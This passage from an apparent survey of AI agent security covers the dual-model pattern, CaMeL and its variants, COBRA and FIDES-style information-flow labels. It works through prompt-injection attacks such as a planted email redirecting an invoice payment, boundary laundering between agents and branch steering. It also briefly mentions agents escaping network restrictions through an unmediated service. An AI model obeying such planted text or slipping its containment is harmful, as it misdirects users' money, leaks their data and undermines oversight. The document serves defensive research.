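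Complete mediation has a low count partly because of where the paper draws the boundary. The paper doesn't mark it for the attack on Claude Code, presumably because the agent's software did apply its approval rule to the command and the rule was wrong. If the boundary is the network connection instead, the name lookup crossed it without a check, and the same attack counts as a failure of mediation. Secure information flow applies to every row because the paper uses the term broadly, covering both secrets going out and strangers' text influencing actions. The table helps readers find several defences against one attack, but eleven selected cases can't show how common each kind of failure is.

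### Whether capable models will defeat the monitor

Complete mediation works only if the agent can't break the monitor. One objection to external controls is that a sufficiently capable model will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past their network restrictions through a shared service that was not fully mediated. An attacker who hijacks an agent with a planted email could use it to search for a similar unchecked path.

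*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures show the principles have to cover the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes, not that containment is inherently ineffective. The paper concedes that this coverage is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. It also expects the monitor to withstand attacks by the agent itself.

The reply also lists advantages of explicit policies. People can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, and they can check the policy and the monitor against a specification instead of only trying known attacks. If the enforcement is correct, a developer can also remove a permitted action knowing that everything the policy previously refused remains forbidden. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because fixing one behaviour may alter another.

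This is a good argument for having a monitor, but it doesn't show that builders can find every path before a capable agent does. After any escape, someone can call the route a failure of mediation, which makes the principle hard to refute and less useful as a prediction. The argument seems strongest for narrow systems. A mail assistant with five tools, no shell and one route to the bank has few paths to examine. A programming agent that can install software and run arbitrary commands has far more, and some go through services its developers didn't build.

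## Privilege separation: one model reads, another decides

A reference monitor checks tool calls from a model that may already be following an attacker's instructions. Privilege separation tries to keep those instructions from reaching the model that makes the calls by having another model read the untrusted text. This works only if the attacker's text can't pass through the reading model to the one that makes the calls.

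### A login server in two processes

OpenSSH is a program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Its server needs high privileges because it starts sessions for any user of the machine. It also processes complicated data from anyone who connects over the network, and a bug in the code that handles this data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

OpenSSH therefore splits the server into two processes. A large process handles the connection and has very few privileges. A small one keeps the high privileges and does only a few jobs, such as creating a terminal session for a user. The large process requests these jobs over a private channel, and the small process checks each request before carrying it out. An attacker who takes over the large process can send requests but can't run code with the server's full privileges. The mail servers Postfix and Dovecot follow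 the same principle.

Privilege separation is harder to copy in an agent because a language model may act on any sentence the other half sends it. In OpenSSH, the small privileged process is ordinary code that accepts a handful of fixed requests, so an English sentence in one of them has no effect. If the model that reads emails can send a summary to the model that makes payments, an attacker's instructions in an email can reach the second model through the summary.

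### Variable names instead of text

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a way to close this channel. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may control it at any moment. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between the two models. It stores untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

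In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the output as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model directs each step without receiving the text of the email or the summary.

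Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to sort text into fixed categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. For example, it can pass on "invoice" or "not an invoice", but not a free-text description of the invoice.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant much more complicated to build, and a single new feature that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. Users may paste hostile text into their own requests. An attacker can also trick the user through the quarantined model's output, for example with a summary containing instructions to copy a block of encoded private data into a website in return for a funny picture.

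Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model has only the variable's name, so it sends the document to the attacker without detecting the change. In the invoice case, the same attack puts the attacker's account number into the payee variable.

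The pattern protects control-flow integrity, meaning that every action the agent takes belongs to a plan the system derived from trusted input. It doesn't protect the data that flows through the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which states such properties as machine-checked definitions, includes a case where this gap leaks a secret. The plan gives the quarantined model an email and the user's private notes, then sends the reply it drafts. Planted text in the email makes the model quote the notes in its draft. The notes then leak through the reply the user asked for, without the attacker adding a tool call.

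### Six patterns and what each gives up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including the dual-model pattern, that aim to prevent untrusted input from triggering any action with harmful side effects once an agent has taken it in. Each design makes the agent less general, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model.

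| Pattern | How the agent works | What an attacker can still influence | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing, through tool results | Any use of what the actions return |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | The arguments of those calls, such as the body of an email | New steps suggested by the data |
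| Map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
| Dual model | A privileged model handles variables, and a quarantined model reads their contents | The contents of the variables | The privileged model's ability to reason about the text |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values that pass through the program | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
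| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The action chosen before the removal | Details of the prompt that would have helped later |

Context minimisation protects against a malicious or careless user, so it does little to protect the mail assistant. The action-selector is too restrictive, because an assistant that never receives search results can't find an amount on an invoice.

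Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with invoices. An agent must find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. One model examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can get itself included in the email, but the attacker could have achieved that by writing a fake invoice. The design works because a yes-or-no answer is enough for this task. It wouldn't be enough for paying an invoice, which requires an account number.

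A fixed list of tools offers only limited protection. In another of their cases, an assistant that organises files on a computer commits in advance to two harmless commands, `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. If the plan does not also fix their arguments, planted text can still make the assistant search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an assistant that handles email and calendars to lose little usefulness by planning in advance, since untrusted data should rarely determine which actions it takes or in what order. But in one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant can plan to extract the request, search the mailbox for the answer and reply. The order of these steps is fixed, but the sender decides what the assistant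 searches for.

Every pattern that passes information back from a quarantined model depends on how strictly the system limits that information. For a programming agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the quarantined model turn untrusted documentation into a bare list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) wondered if that was short enough. An attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which fits the limit and refers to a command that deletes files.

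### CaMeL: a plan, an interpreter and tagged values

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. It keeps the two models and adds checks on the data that passes between them.

Before the agent opens any email, the privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes the entire plan as a program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. The restrictions exclude constructs such as open-ended loops (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

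An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. When it reaches a tool call, it calls the tool and stores the result in a variable. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model along with a schema for the answer, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable too, and the privileged model never receives it.

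The interpreter attaches two kinds of tag to each value. *Sources* record where the value came from, and *readers* record who may receive it. For a calendar event, the readers might be the user and the people invited. When the program computes a value from other values, the new value keeps a record of their sources. CaMeL's developers call the tags capabilities, but they differ from the tickets that Hardy preferred. A ticket gives a program the right to use something, while a tag describes a piece of data so that the interpreter can apply a policy to it.

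Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the arguments and their tags and returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. The policy for changing a password, for example, allows the call only if the new password comes from a trusted source. For an email to an unknown recipient, the system can ask the user instead of refusing.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents and the information they handle. In one example, a plan extracts the sender's address from an email and sends a message to that address. Text planted in the email can't change the message's subject or body because the plan has already fixed both. The address stays marked as untrusted until it reaches the call that sends the message, where a policy can act on the mark.

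The split may also improve privacy. Extracting a value is easier than writing a plan, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could read the user's mail. The company that runs the privileged model would then receive the request but none of the mail.

### The invoice as a program

For the request "find the invoice from the paper supplier and pay it", the privileged model might write:

```
mails   = search_mail("paper supplier invoice")
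invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
              "Extract the amount and account number of the unpaid invoice",
              mails,
              schema = {amount: Euros, account: AccountNumber})
transfer(account = invoice.account, amount = invoice.amount)
```

Suppose the search returns both the genuine invoice and the attacker's email. The attacker can't make the agent forward the mailbox, because no line of the program sends mail. They can't cause a second transfer either. But the note about the change of bank may lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, which fits the schema.

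The interpreter then reaches `transfer` with an amount and an account number that both came from an email. If the policy requires the account number to come from the user or the bank's saved payees, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user. If there is no policy for transfers, the program runs exactly as written and the 480 euros go to the attacker, so splitting the models isn't enough to stop this attack.

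Since the user has paid this supplier before, a better program gets the account from the bank:

```
payee   = get_saved_payee("paper supplier")
mails   = search_mail("paper supplier invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
              "Extract the amount of the unpaid invoice",
              mails,
              schema = {amount: Euros})
transfer(account = payee.account, amount = invoice.amount)
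```

The attacker's account number can no longer reach the payment, whatever the quarantined model outputs. The amount still comes from an email, so the policy has to allow that. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter rule, which bars both the recipient and the amount of a payment from coming from an untrusted source. That rule would also block payment of the genuine invoice, because the amount appears only in the email. The earlier policy's limit of 500 euros would allow the payment.

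### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this makes some rules hard to express, such as a requirement to resolve or escalate every security incident that the agent opens. Checking at run time can also waste work, because if the last line of a long program breaks a rule, the agent has already made every earlier tool call and paid for every earlier use of a model.

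Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the program first. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between them. It labels each point with the tool called there and whether the arguments came from a trusted source. Anything whose source it can't determine in advance counts as untrusted. A model checker, which is a program that searches all possible paths through such a map, then tests rules written in temporal logic. One for the invoice could be

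AG(call_transfer ⇒ account_trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every path". The formula requires the account to be trusted whenever the program makes a transfer. Another operator, AF, means that something eventually happens on every path, so AF(call_transfer) would reject a program that could finish without paying.

The first invoice program breaks the rule about the account. The model checker returns the path that leads to the violation, and CaMeLoT turns it into an explanation for the privileged model, which writes a new program. The new version might be the one that gets the account from the bank. All this happens before the agent opens any mail, so the attacker can't influence the repair.

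Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies fully in this form. The other six depended partly or wholly on facts available only at run time, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks still have to run afterwards. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested seven faulty plans they had written for an agent that responds to security alerts, such as one that cuts a computer off from the network without human approval. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because they had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

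CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, which may catch a plan that is secure but doesn't do what the user asked. A language model picks requirements from a fixed set of forms, such as "the program must eventually call this tool", and ordinary code translates them into logic. On 85 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, the required actions it extracted exactly matched those in the benchmark's correct solutions.

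The researchers also ran all 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the plans. By their counts, CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked 26, including 8 of the 16 banking tasks. The other 22 plans ran but didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeLoT completed 51 tasks and blocked 24. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but many of the blocked tasks needed a value from a source that the policy treated as untrusted. A product could ask the user in those cases, but it would then have to ask about roughly one in four harmless tasks.

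### Several agents, each secure alone

Developers increasingly divide work among agents, with an orchestrator agent delegating to the others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether a group of agents is secure if each one runs CaMeL. They found that such a group is not necessarily secure and built an attack that shows why.

A user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The orchestrator gets the data from a database agent and has its quarantined model summarise it. The planted instruction doesn't change the orchestrator's plan or the database agent's plan, because their privileged models never receive the text. The orchestrator then sends a notification agent the message "Send this summary to Julie via Slack",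 followed by the summary. The notification agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction in the summary and adds a line that sends the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to pass the result of one tool to another tool or agent, which is the usual reason for having several agents.

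In the proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, each message between agents has one part for instructions and another for variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions, while only the receiving program can open the variables. The interpreter refuses any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they move to the next agent. A payment agent would receive the instruction "pay the attached amount to the attached account", with the amount and account as variables.

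To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran the benchmark's 949 pairs of tasks and attacks on five models. The utility column shows how many harmless tasks each model completed without CaMeL.

| Model | Utility without CaMeL | Attacks succeed: no CaMeL | Attacks succeed: CaMeL in each agent | Attacks succeed: multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
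| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **72%** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** | **0.0%** |

Every successful attack on agents with their own copy of CaMeL was boundary laundering. The strongest models already resisted nearly all the attacks without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading much into the zero result for GPT-5.5, since adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model in larger competitions.

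They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures measure only whether attackers could change the plan. In their published examples, the planted text asks for an extra action, such as sending someone a link, which a fixed plan excludes. Nothing would have checked text written to change a value inside a planned call. The results are good evidence that the split protects the plan, but they don't cover the invoice attack.

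The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every influence on a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* identified a flaw in how CaMeL's interpreter does this. Multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw, which Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. If untrusted data causes a line to be skipped, the variable that line would have changed can stay marked as trusted, even though the attacker determined its value.

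Information can also bypass the tags. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a program that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who can read the site's log can count the requests to learn the number. It proposes capping such loops or combining the requests into one. Refusals can leak information too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that CaMeL-style tags stop the earlier leak of private notes through a drafted reply, but an attacker who can see refused calls and their arguments may still learn about the notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in that example.

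### The cost of planning before reading

On AssetOpsBench, which tests teams of agents on questions about industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Better models seem to write plans that anticipate more, so these losses may continue to shrink.

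Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it had read anything. An ordinary agent can make another call when a tool returns something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program. The program above, for example, can't handle an email from the supplier saying that the invoice is available only after logging in to a new website. Letting the privileged model read the email and add a step would bring back the original vulnerability, because the planted note about a change of bank could then alter the program too.

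The privileged model must also be given the format of each tool's output in advance, because its program has to parse that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues added this information to every tool's documentation, as CaMeL's developers had done. Adding it is a small, one-time task for a developer, but standard tool descriptions often leave it out.

Some programs went wrong without any attack because nothing checked that an answer matched the question. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The program continued as if the data were correct. A mail assistant could fail the same way if the quarantined model couldn't find the open invoice and returned last month's, which the program would then pay a second time.

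In one published run, the privileged model had to write about text it hadn't read. The user wanted to invite Dora to Slack and send her feedback on her website. With CaMeL in each agent, the privileged model guessed Dora's email address from the name of her site, although the site gave a different one. With multi-CaMeL, the program extracted the correct address, but the privileged model had already written the feedback into its plan, praising the site's "clean design" and informative content. The page contained only her email address, the planted instruction and one sentence about whose website it was. Peters-Gill and colleagues count this run as a completed task, which suggests that the benchmark's utility scores can fail to reflect a loss of quality.

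CaMeL also takes longer. *ToolFence* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo alongside several other defences, with the same model in both roles, and found it significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt, because writing a whole program takes more output than choosing the next tool.

### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL's plans and policies rely on tools with clear meanings, such as `transfer(account, amount)`, but when an agent operates a screen, its clicks have no clear meaning. The privileged model also can't look at the screen, because a web page may contain an attacker's text.

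*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that a planner can often work without seeing the screen, because the situations in a typical task are fairly predictable. For example, a cookie banner may or may not appear, and a browser may or may not be open. The planner, a privileged model, writes a program with a branch for each possibility. The program repeatedly asks a quarantined model to describe the screen, checks the description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and takes the matching branch.

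These programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program is fallback steps that don't run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design improved some small open models by up to 19%, but leading commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance, which would be a serious drawback for most of their users.

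Those branches also give an attacker a target. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker makes the quarantined model report something false, so that the program takes a branch that suits the attacker without receiving any new instructions. In one version, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The program requests the banner's position, the quarantined model returns the position of the fake, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website. Every step belongs to the approved plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to confirm the first one's answer. They designed attacks against both checks and conclude that such defences can only be probabilistic.

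*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested these attacks on 101 tasks, from bank transfers to changes in medical doses. Splitting the two models made almost no difference. On the tasks that ordinary screen-operating agents could attempt, branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of cases against a standard agent and 89.5% against one with the two models split.

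Their own system, COBRA, adds limits to every branch before the agent looks at any page. A branch that pays a bill might be allowed to contact only the bank, and only to submit a transfer to one account. COBRA uses a modified version of ceLLMate to check web requests instead of clicks, and it checks tool calls the same way. Limits accumulate as the program enters nested branches, and permissions from one branch don't carry over to the next.

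With these limits, no attack succeeded, and COBRA kept 97% of the plain split agent's utility. The test counts an attack as successful when the harmful action breaks the limits in force and gets past the checks, so it shows that COBRA enforces its limits but provides less evidence about harm that stays within them. The strongest protection also needs an agent sitemap for each website, as in ceLLMate. Without one, COBRA can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what it does there.

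COBRA handles the invoice problem by determining which sources may supply each critical value. If neither the user's request nor an authorised source can supply the value, COBRA asks the user for it while writing the plan. For the paper supplier, the bank's list of saved payees could be an authorised source. A new supplier remains a problem, as it does with Progent, because the user doesn't know the account number either.

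## Tracking where data came from: security labels and information flow

To enforce a rule that account numbers must come from the bank's saved payees, the system needs a record of each number's source when the agent requests a payment. By then, a model may have copied the number from an email, reformatted it and put it in a tool call. Information-flow control labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything computed from it, and checks the label before the agent acts. CaMeL's tags are one version of this idea.

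### Why permission to read is not enough

Access control allows or denies each request for a resource. The mail assistant may legitimately need to open the mailbox and to send mail, but together those permissions allow the data theft that Willison's lethal trifecta describes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a gate, which doesn't constrain what the agent does with data after the agent has passed through. The eleven real attacks the paper discusses all involved an improper flow of information.

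A developer could forbid the assistant from sending mail once it has read any, but then it couldn't write to the supplier about the supplier's own invoice. A more useful rule has to consider which data is going to whom.

### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label, following a scheme that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. An integrity label marks data as untrusted (U) if an attacker may have influenced it, and as trusted (T) otherwise. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. The symbol ⊑ orders labels from less to more restrictive, so T ⊑ U. Removing a reader from a confidentiality label makes it more restrictive.

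A value computed from other values receives the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the mildest label that is at least as restrictive as every input's label. If z comes from x and y, then

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y.

For integrity, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U. For confidentiality, only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. If the assistant summarises an email from the supplier together with one from the attacker, only the user may read the summary:

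{user, supplier} ⊔ {user, attacker} = {user}.

### The invoice with labels

The table below lists labels that the data in the invoice task could have. As in Costa and colleagues' work, an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, and the user's request is public.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Text of the supplier's email | Untrusted | User, supplier |
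| Text of the attacker's email | Untrusted | User, attacker |
| Amount and account number extracted from both emails | Untrusted | User |
| User's contact list | Trusted | User |
| Supplier's saved account at the bank | Trusted | User, bank |

The supplier's email is untrusted even though it is genuine, because the system can't tell a genuine invoice from a forged one by reading it. The contact list is trusted only if strangers can't add entries to it, for example by writing to the user.

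Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. A consequential action, such as a transfer, may run only if the decision to make the call and all its arguments are trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader of its contents. If the model choosing the calls has not read either email, the rules give these results:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Transfer to the account number from the emails | Refused, because the account number is untrusted |
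| Transfer to the saved account, with the amount from the emails | Refused, because the amount is untrusted |
| Transfer to the saved account, with an amount the user typed | Allowed |
| Forward the mailbox to the attacker | Refused, because the attacker may not read the other messages |
| Send the supplier a question that quotes its own invoice | Allowed |
| Send the contact list to the supplier | Refused, because the supplier may not read it |

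If the model had read either email, its decisions would be untrusted too, and the first rule would refuse every transfer. The refusal in the second row blocks a payment the user wants, so a developer would again have to exempt the amount from the rule and cap it separately.

The rule for messages doesn't by itself prevent prompt injection. A planted email could still make the assistant send the supplier a rude answer, but not somebody else's mail.

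### Noninterference

Label rules approximate an ideal called noninterference, under which changing secret data never changes anything an outsider can observe. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the data, and write d₁ =_L d₂ if they agree on everything public. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair,

d₁ =_L d₂ implies P(d₁) =_L P(d₂).

The integrity version compares trusted data instead of public data, and requires that changing untrusted data never changes a trusted result. If payments count as trusted results, nothing a stranger writes could affect a payment. This would stop the attacker, but it would also block payment of the genuine invoice, because the amount has to come from the supplier's email.

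Noninterference is also too strict for keeping secrets. Costa and colleagues write that enforcing it would essentially mean forbidding an agent to make publicly visible changes after it had read anything confidential. They aim for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on the data of the particular sequence of tool calls the agent made. Explicit secrecy requires that

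d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Both sides use the same sequence of calls, so the property covers a secret that the agent copies into a message, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's decision to send a message.

### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

A simple way to apply labels to an agent is to keep one label for its whole context. But once the agent reads an email, its context becomes untrusted and it can't pay anyone. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, postpones this by controlling which data reaches the planner, the model that chooses tool calls.

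When a tool returns a result, ordinary code compares each field's label with the label of the planner's context. If the field's label is no more restrictive, the planner receives the text. Otherwise, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. For example, a mailbox search might show the planner each message's date but hide its subject and body.

The planner can pass a variable to a tool by name, and FIDES inserts the contents, with their label, just before the call. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable with the joined label. Finally, it can read the variable's contents itself, but its context then takes on their label, which restricts its later calls. Unlike a CaMeL agent, a FIDES agent can therefore change its plan in response to what a tool returns, but it gives up some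 of its permissions to do so.

Before each call, a policy engine checks the labels on the decision and, if the policy requires, on the arguments. In the invoice task, the planner could follow the same steps as the CaMeL program that takes the account from the bank. If the quarantined model's answer looked odd and the planner opened the email to check, the policy would block the payment.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either agent. The checks therefore account for the security, while hiding data helps the agent complete more tasks under them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks. The last column uses o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons at length before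 answering.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | FIDES with o1, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent in the travel environment because the policy allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding that text in variables gave little benefit. GPT-4o also often used the variables incorrectly.

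The result of zero successful attacks has two qualifications. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A developer labelling a real mailbox wouldn't have a list of attacks to work from. The researchers also excluded attacks that only changed the text of an answer, such as by making the agent recommend a certain hotel, because FIDES doesn't try to stop these.

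More importantly for the invoice, the payment policy they tested checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted and ignored the labels on the arguments. The attacker's account number could still reach the bank in a variable the planner had never opened, so the gap in the dual-model pattern remains.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. Paying a known supplier the amount on its invoice can be data-independent, because the planner can refer to the amount by name. In a data-dependent task, the agent has to know what the data contains before it can choose its next call.

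FIDES can't complete a data-dependent task if the planner has to read untrusted text and then take an action that the policy reserves for trusted contexts. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. They classify about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. How much the policy restricts an agent therefore depends heavily on what people use it for.

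### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, a developer can often trace which variables contributed to a result. A language model computes its output from the whole context, so the safe assumption is that every output depends on every input. If the assistant reads ten emails from ten senders, any message it then writes carries the join of ten labels, and only the user may read it. Labels become useless once everything carries all of them, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion.

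*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a call fails because the agent's context is too untrusted or too confidential, reading more data can't make the call acceptable, because each new input either leaves the context's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive.

Splitting the work among several agents helps to some extent. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates tasks of 20 tool calls divided among five agents. Some calls introduce a sensitive label, and any agent that handles the labelled data keeps the label for the rest of the task. The paper measures the share of calls that introduce the label or run under it.

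Labels spread least when agents could communicate directly, because no intermediate agent picked them up. With four sensitive calls per task, sending everything through a central orchestrator raised the share by about 5 percentage points over direct communication. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents lowered the share. So did using more agents, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. None of the arrangements reliably stopped labels from spreading. The simulation used no language model, and a real policy might permit many of the labelled calls, so the figures don't directly show how many tasks would fail.

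### Tracking influence more precisely

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to avoid giving every output every label, and treats all three as open research. One is to replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. FIDES uses a simple, related method in which a label also records the data's type. A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit, a choice from a fixed list somewhat more, and free text an unlimited amount. A policy could then let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, since one bit is unlikely to contain a working attack.

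Costa and colleagues did not test this feature. It also has a gap, because joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, even though two answers carry two bits. Sixty such answers can encode an 18-digit account number, so a policy would have to limit how many the planner can use.

Another approach is to remove or change each input and measure how the response changes. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a subset of the context that would produce a similar response, then generates the response again from that subset alone. The new response was about as useful as the original and could have a less restrictive label. The model doesn't receive the omitted text the second time, but that text may still have influenced which subset the method chose.

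NeuroTaint, a monitoring system from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), tests whether untrusted input caused a tool call by checking whether the agent would still have made the same call, with the same arguments, if that input had been neutralised. In the invoice case, neutralising the planted email would remove the attacker's account number from the transfer, so the test should identify the email as a cause. NeuroTaint also keeps labels on data in the agent's memory, so it can trace a payment on Thursday to an email from Monday.

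The third proposal is to study the model's internal workings until researchers can follow information through them. RTBAS (Zhong et al., 2025) is a working system that comes close. It uses the model's attention, the weight the model gives to different parts of its context as it writes, to estimate which inputs mattered. Attention is a much cruder guide than the faithful account of a model's computation that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes.

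Each of these methods can underestimate an input's influence, and an attacker would benefit if the system then dropped the "untrusted" label from a planted email. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore never removes a label just because the model appears to have ignored part of its context. This is safer for payments, but it does not stop labels from spreading, so a useful agent also needs controlled exceptions.

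### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification permits a specific release of confidential data. Endorsement lets a program treat specific untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Sending the contact list to the supplier would require declassification, and paying the amount on an emailed invoice would require endorsement, at least under the strict rule for transfers.

The safety of these exceptions depends on who can authorise them. FIDES lets an agent send a message to someone outside the list of permitted readers if the decision to send it is trusted, on the assumption that the user intended the release. The policy would allow the release if the user typed "send my contacts to the supplier", but the same sentence in an email would not authorise it. Researchers call this restriction robust declassification.

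A model that has read untrusted text shouldn't be able to grant exceptions. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model's explanation serve as evidence but doesn't let it clear a label. *SPA* (2026) gives a quarantined model's output the combined label of its inputs, so an attacker can't make text trusted by having the model rewrite it.

Proof of origin can support an exception, for example if a known maintainer has signed technical documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that such proof doesn't make the content safe or correct. A mail server may confirm that an invoice came from the supplier's address, but the account number could still be false if somebody has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

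APPA, whose corresponding author works at the software company Archestra, separates three kinds of exception:

- An authority approves one exact call. The approval doesn't change any labels or apply to later calls. The authority can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, although choosing a model makes security depend on its judgement again.
- A sanitizer produces a cleaned copy of the data, for example with personal details removed, and the copy can have a less restrictive label.
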